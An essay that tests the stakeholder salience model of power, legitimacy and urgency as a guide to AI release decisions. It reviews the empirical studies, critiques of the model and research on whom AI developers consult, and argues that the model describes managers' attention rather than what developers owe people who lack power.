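# The stakeholder salience model and AI release decisions: weighing urgent claims that lack power

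## The salience model and the release decision

An AI company about to launch a new system has to decide whose interests will shape the launch. The system may take over part of the work of translators and programmers, and the company may have trained it on books and pictures without their makers' consent. The system will answer users whom nobody at the company will ever meet, and it will affect people who do not use it, such as a job applicant whose CV it sorts or a family living beside the data centre that runs it. Few of these people can make the company listen, though investors, large customers and regulators usually can.

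Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997), in *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, proposed that managers look for three attributes in the parties around a firm: power, legitimacy and urgency. The more of these attributes managers see in a party, the more priority they give its claims over competing ones. Mitchell, Agle and Wood called this priority "salience". *Stakeholder Identification and Salience After 20 Years* (Wood, Mitchell and colleagues, 2018) surveys the scholarship that grew out of the theory.

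The question here is whether an AI developer can use the same sorting to decide which affected people should influence a release decision, meaning a choice to launch, restrict, delay, change or withdraw a system. The 1997 paper describes whom managers notice, which leaves open whom they should notice.

### Freeman's definition and its breadth

The word "stakeholder" began with a narrow meaning. Freeman (1984), in *Strategic Management*, traced it to a 1963 internal memorandum at the Stanford Research Institute, where it covered the groups whose support an organisation needs to survive. The institute listed these as shareowners, employees, customers, suppliers, lenders and society. In 1968 the Swedish organisation theorist Eric Rhenman defined stakeholders as those who depend on the company and on whom the company depends. Freeman objected that requiring both could exclude important groups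 who depend on a firm that does not depend on them. An illustrator whose style an image generator imitates is in that position, as is a tenant whose application a screening model rejects, because the developer can carry on without them.

Freeman's definition of a stakeholder includes people who lack power, because it covers any group or individual who can affect the achievement of an organisation's objectives or is affected by it. Managers have an obvious reason to pay attention to people who can wreck their plans. Freeman's reason for including those who are only affected was also strategic. Groups that had no effect on firms twenty years earlier had since become able to affect them, largely because firms had ignored what they were doing to those groups. Paying attention to affected groups therefore helps managers anticipate future opposition.

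Freeman knew that this argument was prudential. He deliberately used "legitimate" in a weak sense, calling a group legitimate if it was worth a manager's time, whatever the merits of its demands. He left for later the question of whether all stakeholders have an equally good claim on the firm's resources.

When applied to AI, the definition includes almost everyone. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) raises the question of whether everyone is a stakeholder in a system that is open to the public. Designers usually involve stakeholders through small groups or community representatives, and it is not clear how to involve a whole population.

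Mitchell and colleagues had the same worry about companies. They accepted that a large firm can affect almost anyone, but managers have limited time, attention and patience, and can't act on a list of almost everyone. The narrower definitions in use at the time shortened the list by requiring, for example, a contract or a moral claim, but they left out people who had neither and could still bring the firm to a halt. Mitchell and colleagues therefore started from Freeman's broad definition, so as not to exclude anyone arbitrarily, and then ranked the stakeholders.

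### Three attributes, seven classes

Power is the ability to impose one's will on the firm. It can work by force, by money or goods, or by symbols such as prestige and public esteem. A court can use force, a customer with a large contract can use money, and an admired scientist who refuses to be associated with a product may have symbolic power.

The salience model uses the sociologist Mark Suchman's definition of legitimacy, a shared perception that an entity's actions are proper within some system of norms. This makes legitimacy a matter of what people think, a choice later writers have disputed.

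Urgency is the degree to which a claim calls for immediate attention. It requires that delay be unacceptable to the claimant and that the matter be critical to them. A hospital whose triage software has just started giving wrong answers meets both conditions, while a hobbyist who wants a bug fixed by tonight meets only the first.

Seven combinations are possible, and the authors named each one. Parties with no attribute at all are non-stakeholders.

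| Class | Attributes | Expected salience | An AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Power | Low | A broadcaster with a huge audience that has so far taken no interest in the developer |
| Discretionary | Legitimacy | Low | A charity that runs its helpline on free credits from the developer |
| Demanding | Urgency | Low | A researcher with a paper due who studies software for predicting reoffending |
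| Dominant | Power and legitimacy | Moderate | Shareholders of a listed developer in an ordinary quarter |
| Dependent | Legitimacy and urgency | Moderate | A woman whose face strangers are putting into fake sexual images with the developer's image generator |
| Dangerous | Power and urgency | Moderate | Thieves who have the developer's source code and want a ransom by Friday |
| Definitive | Power, legitimacy and urgency | High | A court that has ordered the developer to switch off a feature within days |
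| Non-stakeholder | None | None | A future job applicant whom the system will one day assess, who has not heard of it and whom no manager has thought about |

The researcher appears in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026), a paper about how scholars of human–computer interaction define their concepts. Mitchell and colleagues compared this class, demanding stakeholders, to mosquitoes buzzing in managers' ears, a nuisance that deserves passing attention at most.

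The job applicant in the last row is a stakeholder on Freeman's definition, because the system will affect her. The salience model leaves her out, because every attribute depends on a claim that somebody presses or a standing that managers recognise, and she has neither yet. Much of the affected public (the people whose lives a deployed system changes, whether or not they use it) is probably in her position on launch day.

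Dominant stakeholders are at the other extreme. Mitchell and colleagues expected firms to have standing arrangements for them, such as an investor relations office or seats on the board. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. It now has public shareholders, and shareholders can become definitive quickly. The 1997 paper gives the example of 1993, when shares in IBM, General Motors, Kodak and other companies plummeted, investors decided the matter was urgent, and the top managers were removed.

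### Counting attributes

The model's central claim, Proposition 1, is that a stakeholder's salience rises with the number of attributes managers perceive it to have. Salience will be low where managers perceive one attribute, moderate where they perceive two, and high where they perceive all three.

Under this rule, dominant, dependent and dangerous parties rank equally because each has two attributes. The shareholders, the woman in the fake images and the thieves with the source code would all receive moderate attention, so the model would not help a developer choose among them.

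Part of the trouble is that the count treats each attribute as either present or absent. The paper acknowledges that this is a simplification and that each attribute is a matter of degree. But measuring degrees would not by itself break the tie, because the proposition doesn't specify how much power is worth how much legitimacy. The paper's descriptions of the classes are more informative here than the count. They suggest that dominant and dependent stakeholders are not equals, since dominant stakeholders have offices and reports devoted to them, while dependent ones must rely on others for the power to get anything done.

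Writers on AI who borrow the salience attributes have tended to change the list. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of the chains of companies that supply and build AI systems, uses only power and urgency, on the grounds that these chains are too new for anyone to have settled who is legitimate in them. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) adds harm as a fourth criterion. If harm counted as an attribute, the woman in the fake images would have three of the four, and the shareholders would have two in an ordinary quarter.

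*AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* (2024), a guide for project teams, keeps the phrase "stakeholder salience" but uses it for different questions, including which affected groups have the greatest needs and which have limited influence. A team following the guide might rank first the people whom a busy manager would overlook on the 1997 account. The changes suggest that people who want to use the model for AI find the original count of attributes unsatisfactory, though they disagree about what is wrong with it.

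### How a party changes class

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the dependent class with the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, in March 1989 and spilled about eleven million gallons of crude oil. The people living around the Sound had a claim on Exxon that few would call improper, and it was urgent because the oil was already in the water, but they had no real means of making Exxon act. Mitchell and colleagues also include marine mammals, birds and even the natural environment in this class, since they too had no real means of making Exxon act on their urgent claims.

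The residents' claims could then be met only if Exxon's managers acted on their own values or a more powerful party took up the claims. According to the paper, it took the Alaska state government and the courts to get them satisfied. Both were dominant stakeholders, with power and legitimacy, and they acted as guardians of the region's citizens, animals and ecosystems. A guardian in this sense is any powerful party, such as a court, regulator or union, that takes up the claim of a party without power. Once the guardians had adopted the residents' claims, those claims had power, legitimacy and urgency, and the residents moved from dependent to definitive stakeholders.

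The residents had high salience but did not get all they asked for, or get it soon. In 1994 a jury awarded fishers, landowners and others $5 billion in punitive damages against Exxon. The case went on until 2008, when the US Supreme Court cut the award to about $500 million.

The example also fits poorly with Proposition 1. Counting attributes gives the residents moderate salience from the first day, as much as the state government had on an ordinary day before the spill. Yet legitimacy and urgency did not get the residents far until someone lent them power. If that is typical, power affects salience more than either of the other attributes, and the three should not count equally.

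A guardian has to learn of a claim before taking it up, and this is also harder with AI. Everyone could see the oil, so Alaska's government knew within hours that there were claims to take up. But the harm from an AI system is often invisible before launch and scattered afterwards.

The paper's other main example of a stakeholder changing class is the African National Congress (ANC), the party that fought apartheid in South Africa. To managers of companies operating there, the ANC was at first a demanding stakeholder, with an urgent claim but no power and, under the ruling government's norms, no legitimacy. Using coercion gave it power and made it a dangerous stakeholder, but not a definitive one. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the ANC got further by gaining legitimacy while giving up coercion. For a time it was therefore a dependent stakeholder, with an urgent and widely recognised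 claim but no power. Investors around the world then became its guardians. When it won free national elections in 1994, it had power and legitimacy in its own right.

The moral case against apartheid was equally good throughout this story, but others' view of the ANC changed, and so did its ability to affect them. An AI developer who sorts the parties once, shortly before launch, learns only where they stand that week. Parties can also lose attributes. For example, a regulator whose deadline has passed is no longer urgent and is merely dominant again. These shifts make Freeman's argument for including the merely affected look stronger, since some people with no attributes at launch will have two or three a year later.

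### What a release decision is, and who takes it

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, replaced the usual choice between open and closed release with six levels of access: fully closed, where outsiders cannot use the system; gradual or staged; hosted on the developer's own site; available through the cloud or an API (an interface that lets other companies' software call the model); downloadable, where outsiders can copy the model itself; and fully open. With each step toward openness, the developer gives up some control and power becomes less concentrated in its hands. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) begins from this scale.

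A position on this scale is only part of the decision. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the procedures companies use to decide whether, how and under what conditions to release a system. *Beyond Release* (2025) adds that a release decision covers both whether a component is available and who may have it, and that availability alone does not determine what happens next. For example, a model that anyone may download is of little use to someone without the computers to run it.

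In practice a developer has roughly these options:

- **Full launch**, to everyone the developer is willing to serve.
- **Staged or restricted access**, in which a small, selected group gets the system first, or only certain kinds of user get it at all.
- **Delay**, for a fixed period or until the system meets some condition.
- **Added safeguards**, such as a filter that refuses certain requests, with the launch otherwise going ahead.
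- **Withdrawal** of a system or feature already in use.

Different claimants want different options from this list. A filter that reliably refuses to make sexual pictures of real people might satisfy the woman in the fake images, and the developer would not need to hold back the whole image generator for her. A filter would not help an illustrator who is losing commissions, and a delay would mostly postpone the loss. So whose claim counts depends partly on which options the developer takes seriously.

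Release options also differ in whether the developer can reverse them. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a few selected deployers on a hosted interface, because the developer can then update or shut down every instance with little disruption if something goes wrong. For developers who want to publish a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), the same document describes a period of closed access first, after which the developer publishes the weights only if it is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk. Once the weights are published, other people have copies on their own machines and nobody can recall them all. A dependent party that finds its guardian two years after launch can therefore still hope for withdrawal only if the model has stayed on a hosted interface.

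Anthropic recently used one of these options. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development. The company also delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks. Only the pause is a release decision, since a model that does not yet exist reaches nobody. According to Ortutay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no specific incident prompted the training delay.

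The announcement came eleven days after Anthropic gained its public shareholders. Managers may have been acting on their own values, one of the two routes open to dependent parties in the *Exxon Valdez* example. But Ortutay also notes that watchdogs had been calling for a slowdown for years and that the pressure had grown in recent months, so the case does not separate values from pressure. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is consistent with both, because it includes the developer holding a model back at signs of trouble, by choice or under obligation, among the things that decide whether people keep control of it.

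A handful of executives usually make a company's release decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends what safeguards a system needs. The group can recommend approving deployment, or it can ask for more evaluation or stronger protections. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the result.

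Anthropic's arrangements have been similar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which left deployment questions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Outsiders gained a small role in April 2026, when Anthropic authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management, to request external review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

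OpenAI's framework concerns severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* concentrates on catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to the company's usage policy and its research on societal impacts. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks. A credible warning that a model could help someone build a biological weapon therefore has a formal route to the people who decide on release. A complaint from an illustrator or the family beside the data centre has to reach them some other way, perhaps through a lawsuit, a newspaper or a regulator.

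## Whether a theory of managers' attention can say who ought to count

In the salience model, an illustrator who has to sue before a developer's executives will listen to her lacks power. The model predicts that the executives will give her claim less priority than an equally legitimate and urgent claim from a large customer. Even if managers do tend to pass over people like her, it doesn't follow that they are right to. An executive deciding whom to consult before a launch could still mistake the model's predictions for advice, because the 1997 paper describes seven classes of stakeholder and the salience to expect for each.

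### Two questions in one paper

Mitchell and colleagues separated a normative question, whom managers should regard as stakeholders, from a descriptive one, whom managers in fact heed and under what conditions. Their theory of salience addresses the descriptive question. They claimed that managers attend to some classes of stakeholders more than others, either to achieve certain ends or because of how they perceive the parties around them. They wrote that they were not arguing that managers should attend to any particular class.

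Other passages in the same paper go further. The authors based their classes on a "normative assumption" that the three attributes identify the parties to whom managers should pay attention. Near the end they wrote of the stakeholders who "do really count". The subtitle presents the paper as defining "the principle of who and what really counts", which could mean who and what matters to managers or who and what matters morally.

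The passages are consistent if the normative assumption settles only who is a stakeholder, and the descriptive theory predicts how managers will rank those stakeholders. The paper then gives advice about whom to include but not about how to rank them. This is the most charitable reading and probably the intended one, but the advice still needs a defence, because it counts thieves with stolen source code as stakeholders but not the job applicant whom the system will one day assess.

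The origin of the attributes doesn't provide that defence. *Taking stock of the stakeholder salience tradition* (Khurram, Pestre and Charreire Petit, 2019) reports that the model combines more than twenty studies from fields such as agency theory, resource dependence and institutional theory. These are largely theories of how firms behave. Resource dependence theory, for example, explains why a firm tends to do what its main funders and suppliers want, but not whether they deserve that influence.

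Later scholars have also moved between asking whom managers attend to and asking who ought to count. Khurram and colleagues describe the model as a theory of whom managers consider to be stakeholders, but also recommend it as a powerful tool for identifying and prioritising stakeholders. People who use such a tool will normally act on the priorities it gives. The 1997 paper had more than 12,600 citations by March 2019, so the ambiguity has reached many readers.

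### The argument for using the model as a guide

A developer who wanted to justify following the model would need an argument roughly like this:

1. A developer cannot attend to everyone whom a release will affect.
2. Power, legitimacy and urgency track what makes a claim merit attention.
3. So the more of these attributes a party has, the stronger its call on the developer.

The first premise is true, since executives can meet only so many people before a launch. But a release decision can take account of people they never meet. A filter against fake sexual pictures, for example, protects everyone whose photograph is online without the developer having to hear from each of them. Limited attention also means only that the developer needs some way of choosing whose claims to consider, which could be drawing lots or starting with the gravest harms.

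The argument depends mostly on the second premise. It is plausible for legitimacy, since a claim that most people recognise as proper is more likely to be good than one that most people reject, though the example of the African National Congress shows how wrong a society's official norms can be. The premise is also plausible for urgency, because some harms cannot be repaired if help comes late, but it is much harder to defend for power.

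Suppose strangers use the same image generator to make fake sexual pictures of two women, an actress with ten million followers and a schoolteacher. Both want the developer to stop it today, and nearly everyone would agree that both are entitled to ask. The actress is a definitive stakeholder because she can also embarrass the company in public, while the teacher, who can't, is a dependent one. The model's prediction that the actress will get a faster and fuller answer is probably right. But using the model as guidance would mean giving the actress priority on purpose, and nothing about the teacher's situation seems to justify that. If anything, the teacher has the stronger claim, because the actress has lawyers and a publicist while the teacher may have no remedy unless the developer chooses to act.

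A defender of the model might answer that power often accompanies something that does matter. For instance, a court can force the developer to switch off a feature, and the developer ought to comply. But the reason it ought to comply is the court's legal authority, which already falls under legitimacy in the model. The thieves with the source code can also force the developer to act, and few people would think that this entitles them to the ransom.

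Mitchell and colleagues instead argued that managers must attend to power and urgency, however distasteful the results, to serve the legal and moral interests of legitimate stakeholders. A firm that ignores powerful parties may lose the ability to meet anyone's claims. If the thieves publish the image generator's code and weights, anyone can run a copy without the filter, and the developer can do little for either woman. A developer that loses its investors may also be unable to pay the staff who maintain the filter and answer complaints.

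This is a good reason to watch powerful parties, but it gives no weight to their demands. The developer may have to negotiate with the thieves, or call the police and secure its systems, but it would do so to protect the people a leak would hurt. Salience is by definition priority among competing claims, and the reply doesn't show that the thieves' claim should have any. The reply also assumes that managers already know which claims are legitimate, since those are the claims the firm must stay able to meet.

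The reply applies only where ignoring a powerful party really would leave the firm unable to act. An executive can say of almost any investor's request that refusing it would endanger the company and everyone who relies on it, and sometimes that is true. But if the investor wants a launch in March and the safety staff want it in May, somebody should ask what the company would lose by waiting. Even if the danger is real and the developer has to deal with somebody else before it can help the teacher, her claim is no weaker.

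### What the tests found

The argument for using the model to decide who ought to count fails for power, one of its three attributes, but the model could still accurately describe who gets managers' attention. In *Who matters to CEOs?*, Agle, Mitchell and Sonnenfeld (1999) ran an early test of the model with data from the chief executives of 80 large US firms. They found strong support for the link between stakeholders' power, legitimacy and urgency and their salience. They also measured seven of the executives' values, some self-regarding and some concerned with others, but Khurram and colleagues report that these values made no difference to the link.

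The result supports Proposition 1, but the chief executives rated both the attributes and salience. An executive who has long ignored a group may rate its claims as improper or not urgent, so part of the correlation could come from both ratings reflecting the same attitude. The model concerns the attributes that managers perceive, so this doesn't refute it. But a strong correlation between perceived attributes and salience doesn't show whether the perceptions were accurate.

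The pattern may also depend on the kind of firm. Burton and Goldsby (2005), in *Stakeholder Salience and Corporate Performance*, essentially repeated the study with small-business managers. Their results resembled the earlier ones in some ways and differed in others.

In *A Case Study of Stakeholder Identification and Prioritization by Managers*, Parent and Deephouse (2007) studied the organising committees of two large sporting events, the Pan American Games and the Games of La Francophonie, mainly by interviewing managers at three levels of the hierarchy. They too found that stakeholders with more attributes had more salience. Power had the greatest effect, followed by urgency and then legitimacy. A manager's level and role also affected which stakeholders they identified and how salient those stakeholders seemed.

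Most of the stakeholders in the two committees' cases were definitive, dominant or dormant, all classes that have power. Dependent stakeholders, who lack it, hardly appeared. The two events may have affected few such people, though a large sporting event usually has neighbours who must put up with noise and closed roads, or the managers may not have thought of them. It is hard to tell these explanations apart in a study that relies mostly on managers' accounts. The difference is important for a developer, because in the second case the managers have already overlooked people the event affects.

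Some researchers have worked from records instead. Magness (2008) used secondary data and found support for the model, including its claim that a party's status as a stakeholder is temporary and depends on how managers see that party. Eesley and Lenox (2006) used archival material and also found that the attributes were important drivers of salience. They suggested judging a claim separately from the party that makes it, since an organisation's reputation may not match the strength of its claim. They also suggested measuring a stakeholder's power relative to the firm's. A lawsuit that would frighten a start-up's managers might hardly trouble those at a developer with billions in the bank.

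Khurram and colleagues reviewed 57 articles published up to 2017, selected from more than 700 search results. Thirteen of the articles tested the model at a single point in time, and these broadly supported the link between attributes and salience. One of them, a survey by Mattingly (2007), found that firms cooperate more with stakeholders who have power and legitimacy, while they communicate with those who have urgency. This finding suggests that attention takes more than one form. A developer might publish a sympathetic statement for the people its image generator has hurt, and change the product only when a large customer complains.

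The review found much less evidence about change over time, although the 1997 paper emphasized how parties move from one class to another. Fourteen articles studied this, but many were case studies or conceptual papers, and Khurram and colleagues judged that the articles fell well short of a real analysis of change. The reviewers knew of only one study that had tested the relationship statistically at several points in time, and two of them had written it. So the model is better supported as a description of whom managers heed today than as a forecast of whom they will heed a year after launch.

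Scholars also disagree about which attribute matters most. Agle and colleagues found urgency one of the best predictors of salience, while Parent and Deephouse put power first, as did a later study by Yang, Wang and Jin (2014). Neville, Bell and Whitwell (2011) argued that urgency has no place in identifying stakeholders. The studies covered different kinds of organisation, which may explain part of the disagreement. But if the attributes' weights vary between organisations, counting attributes will often give the wrong ranking.

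### A ranking that depends on the company

Jones, Felps and Bigley (2007) gave a reason to expect the weights to change. In *Ethical Theory and Stakeholder-Related Decisions*, they argued that firms have different "stakeholder cultures", meaning shared beliefs about how to treat the parties around them. The five cultures they described range from amoral ones, where people pursue their own interests, through ones whose morality extends to shareholders, to ones that care about the interests of all stakeholders. They expected power to count for more in self-regarding cultures and moral legitimacy in cultures that consider others' interests.

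The evidence at least partly supports them. *Examining the association between stakeholder culture, stakeholder salience and stakeholder engagement activities*, a study of 292 mid-level managers, found that managers in different stakeholder cultures weighed power, legitimacy and urgency differently. In the 1999 study, by contrast, chief executives' values made no difference. A company's culture may matter more than its chief executive's personal values, but the two studies' designs are too different to settle that.

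If culture does change the weights, that is a further problem with using salience as a guide. Two developers might sell similar image generators, one with a self-regarding culture and the other with a broadly moral one. The schoolteacher would have low salience at the first company and high salience at the second, even though the pictures and her request were the same. What a company owes her can't depend on how much its staff care about people like her, because a developer could then reduce its obligations by hiring less considerate managers.

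### Criticism of the managers' point of view

Tashman and Raelin (2013) objected that managers' perceptions are too narrow a basis for deciding which interests matter to a firm. As Khurram and colleagues summarise the argument, managers can miss or ignore parties who matter because they have a limited capacity to take in and sort information and may also be opportunistic. Tashman and Raelin therefore wanted salience to depend also on the perceptions of the stakeholder in question and of other stakeholders, on institutional expectations, and on "hypernorms", which are moral principles basic enough to apply across societies.

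Under this revision, managers can be wrong about how much a party matters. In the 1997 model, a party whom managers fail to notice has low salience, whereas for Tashman and Raelin the same party may be highly important to a firm whose managers have misjudged it. The revised model still needs an account of which hypernorms there are and what to do when the points of view conflict. Those are moral questions that surveys of chief executives won't answer. Khurram and colleagues add that managers can overestimate a party's attributes, and that hardly any empirical research has examined misperception in either direction.

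Derry (2012), in *Reclaiming Marginalized Stakeholders*, went further, arguing that researchers should give up the search for who and what really counts because it assumes that managers decide which stakeholders are legitimate. Derry was thinking of workers with few rights or protections, and held researchers responsible for the effects of the models they build. The criticism has more force against salience as a standard than against the model as a description, since someone who wants to change how managers treat such workers has good reason to find out how managers treat them now.

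Ali (2017), in *Stakeholder Salience for Stakeholder Firms*, kept a scheme of salience but insisted that stakeholder theory is a normative theory of management. The scheme is meant for firms that already take a broad view of their stakeholders. Ali also added a new attribute, organisation, because managers may fail to recognise a group with a legitimate claim until its members combine and speak together. Many people affected by AI systems have legitimate claims but are not organised in this way. For example, thousands of tenants rejected by the same screening model may never learn about one another.

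*Stakeholder Prioritization Work* (Mitchell, Lee and Agle, 2017), a later paper by two of the salience model's founders and a colleague, suggested that future research look at stakeholder inclusivity and develop tools for managers with several objectives at once.

In the founders' twenty-year review, Wood and colleagues sorted the contributions of the most influential later papers, compared the issues of 1997 with those of their own day, and used main path analysis, which follows citations to trace how a field developed. They presented the review as a contribution to explaining how managers identify stakeholders and assess their salience, so they still described the central problem as explaining what managers do.

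### Prediction, protection and obligation

A developer might use the salience model to predict whom it will overlook, to protect itself, or to decide what it owes people. The evidence supports some of these uses much better than others.

The salience model is best used for prediction. Before a launch, a developer could list the parties the system will affect, note which attributes its executives see in each, and pick out those with a legitimate or urgent claim but no power. The model gives reason to expect that the company will neglect these people, so somebody should find out how the release will affect them. That obligation rests on the ordinary moral view that their interests matter, not on the model, which only shows where that view is most likely to be ignored.

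This works badly if the executives do all the marking, because they would miss the same people they already overlook. Parent and Deephouse found that managers' level and role affect whom they notice, so it probably makes sense to ask people throughout the company. The staff who answer complaints may know about the schoolteacher long before the chief executive does. Outsiders should add names too, since people with none of the attributes won't appear on the managers' list.

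A lack of complaints is also poor evidence that nobody objects. In a study of British water and electricity companies, Harvey and Schaefer (2001) found that parties were less likely to press claims when managers saw none of the attributes in them, perhaps because they expected no answer. If a developer hears nothing from tenants or job applicants, its own inattention may therefore be the reason.

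The model is of some help in protecting the firm. A company that wants to know who could stop a launch is right to ask about power, and the model's dormant class covers powerful parties that have no grievance now but may acquire one. The ranking is less useful, because it gives a dormant broadcaster low salience even though one programme could turn the public against a product. A company needs to estimate how likely each party is to act and how much damage it could do. Agle and colleagues found no link between salience and financial performance, so their study gives a company little reason to expect better financial results from attending to stakeholders in the model's order.

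The model alone gives no basis for deciding what a developer owes people. It can help with the facts, such as whose claim is urgent and whose claim others already recognise. But it ranks people who lack power lower without giving a moral reason, and the ranking may change with the company's culture. The developer in the case of the two women can still use the prediction that it will answer the actress first. It can put both complaints in one queue and hide each woman's follower count from the staff who sort them.

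## Power, and how people without it get a hearing

Putting every complaint in one queue keeps power out of the decision, but executives could drop the queue next month and the schoolteacher couldn't stop them. People in her position need a way to get a hearing that doesn't rely on the developer's goodwill. What would work depends partly on the kind of power they lack.

### Three kinds of power

Mitchell and colleagues borrowed their three kinds of power from the sociologist Amitai Etzioni. In *A Comparative Analysis of Complex Organizations* (1961), Etzioni asked why people at the bottom of an organisation obey those at the top. Prisons rely mainly on coercive power (force and restraint), businesses on utilitarian power (wages and other material rewards), and churches on normative power (symbols such as honour and esteem). Mitchell and colleagues reversed the scheme to describe how other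 parties get a firm to do what they want.

| Party | Coercive power | Utilitarian power | Normative power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Can order a product off the market, with courts and police behind them | Can impose fines | Can issue a public warning |
| Large customers | None | Can take a contract to a competitor | Can lend or withdraw a respected name |
| Investors | None | Can refuse new money or sell their shares | Can declare a loss of confidence |
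| Key staff | None | Can leave for a competitor | Can resign publicly over a launch |
| The press | None | Little | Can change what the public thinks of the company |
| Individual users | None | One subscription each | A complaint that might spread online |
| Bystanders | None | Nothing to withhold | Public sympathy, if anyone hears of them |

The columns sometimes overlap. A fine takes money, but it is also coercive, because a developer pays it knowing that the state could otherwise seize its assets. Users and bystanders can sometimes sue, though the court then exercises the force.

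Key staff can have a lot of utilitarian power. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within a week. Engineers with that much leverage could probably also delay a launch they thought reckless. The people who label training data rarely have this power, because a developer can replace them easily.

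The press has to work through other people, because a critical article does a developer little harm unless customers leave, regulators open an inquiry or staff become ashamed of the product. Normative power often works by getting others to use their own power, so it is especially useful to people who have no other kind.

Etzioni also thought that each kind of power tends to produce its own kind of compliance. People under force resent it, people working for pay calculate what they gain, and people who share an organisation's values commit themselves. If firms behave similarly, a developer under a court order will do what the order says but look for ways round it, while one whose staff believe in a safeguard will maintain it even when nobody is checking.

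### Powerless, unorganised or unaware

When one subscriber cancels, a large developer loses perhaps twenty dollars a month and no executive notices, but executives would notice the same day if a million cancelled together. Users therefore often lack organisation rather than power. Tenants rejected by a screening model could organise too, but they have no payments to withhold, because the landlord pays for the model. They could go to a newspaper or sue together, but would then depend on an editor or a judge.

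Other people have power and don't know it. Mitchell and colleagues noted that a party may be unaware of an attribute it has, or may choose not to act on it. European data protection law, for instance, gives people some rights to contest important decisions that software makes about them without human involvement. A tenant who does not know that software made the decision will not use those rights.

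A developer that confuses these conditions will offer the wrong help. Telling applicants that a model assessed them helps those who didn't know, but it does little for those who understand what happened and have no way to challenge it. A user forum lets scattered customers find one another, but it doesn't help bystanders, who have no account to log in with.

### When dependence becomes domination

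The salience model predicts that managers will pay less attention to a party that lacks power. *Ethical Risk for AI* (Douglas, Lacey and Howard, 2025) treats that lack of power as a source of obligations. It distinguishes three roles around any risk: the decision-maker chooses whether to take it, the beneficiary gains from it, and the risk-exposed party may suffer from it. A programmer who tries out an experimental tool on her own laptop holds all three roles. When different people hold them, those who are exposed to a risk but don't decide whether to take it depend on those who do.

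The developer of an image generator makes the decisions and benefits from them, while the schoolteacher in the fake pictures only bears the risk. Douglas and colleagues classify this relationship as a negative externality. Paying customers can be in a better position. Microsoft, for example, promised users of some of its AI tools that it would pay their legal costs if what they made with the tools infringed copyright, taking on a risk its customers would otherwise have borne. Microsoft had a commercial reason to do this, since companies might otherwise have hesitated to buy the tools, but a developer has no similar reason to promise the teacher anything.

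Dependence can be harmless, as it usually is between a patient and a good surgeon. Douglas and colleagues adopt the idea from republican political theory that dependence becomes domination when the stronger party's power is arbitrary. Power is arbitrary to the extent that it lacks effective outside limits in the form of rules, procedures or goals that everyone knows about. It is not arbitrary if the people exposed to the risk have asked the decision-maker to decide for them and can hold that person to account.

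Douglas and colleagues illustrate the difference with robotaxis, an example from the philosophers Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm. Passengers depend on the company that runs the cars, but they chose to get in and the company is accountable to them. Pedestrians and other drivers made no such choice. They cannot keep the cars off their roads except by campaigning for a ban, and only traffic law limits the risks the company may expose them to. The company therefore dominates the pedestrians but not the passengers. This holds even if no pedestrian is hurt, because pedestrians are still subject to the company's decisions.

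Douglas and colleagues think that a developer's ethical responsibilities, along with the law, can keep dependence from turning into domination. This seems to overestimate the ethical responsibilities. If the developer alone interprets a duty and checks whether it has met it, nothing outside the developer limits its power. With luck, the teacher might face conscientious executives, but she would have no protection if less conscientious ones replaced them.

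The idea of domination is also broad. Almost every product imposes some risk on strangers who had no say, and nobody thinks that each of them should be able to veto it. So domination doesn't show that a release is wrong or determine whose claim should come first. But it does explain why a lack of power can strengthen a claim to a hearing, which the salience model cannot do. It also suggests testing any arrangement for hearing these claims by asking whether the developer could end it when it became inconvenient.

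### Whom AI developers consult

The simplest way for people to get a hearing is for the developer to ask for their views. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared official advice on this with what practitioners do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, none of them private companies. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving stakeholders, in part to shift decision-making power towards the people a system affects.

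Kallina and colleagues then surveyed 130 people who work on AI, recruiting 99 of them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Respondents answered most questions about one particular system they had worked on, so that they would report what had happened rather than what they considered good practice. Ten also gave interviews, most lasting an hour or more.

Among the respondents, 32% said that their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% had involved such people. So about two-thirds or more of those who knew that their system affected non-users had left them out. Similarly, 28% said that their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public. By comparison, 58% had involved typical end-users.

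The researchers also tested whether teams were more likely to involve a group they expected the system to affect, and found no significant difference. The test was weak for the public, since 4% of the sample is about five people. But if expected effects strongly influenced whom teams consulted, some sign of this should have appeared among users or non-users.

Companies mostly consulted people to make a better product. The most common reason, chosen by 58% of respondents, was to understand stakeholders' needs, while 11% chose giving some agency to the people the system affects. Companies mainly had external stakeholders test prototypes or try out the interface, after managers had decided what the system was for. None of the ten interviewees described setting a system's objectives together with its users or with the non-users it would affect.

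One interviewee had found serious risks to a vulnerable group and reported them to management. The group's vulnerability alone did not persuade the managers to act, and they replied that the company would do something once bad press threatened its numbers. In Etzioni's terms, they were waiting for normative power to have financial consequences.

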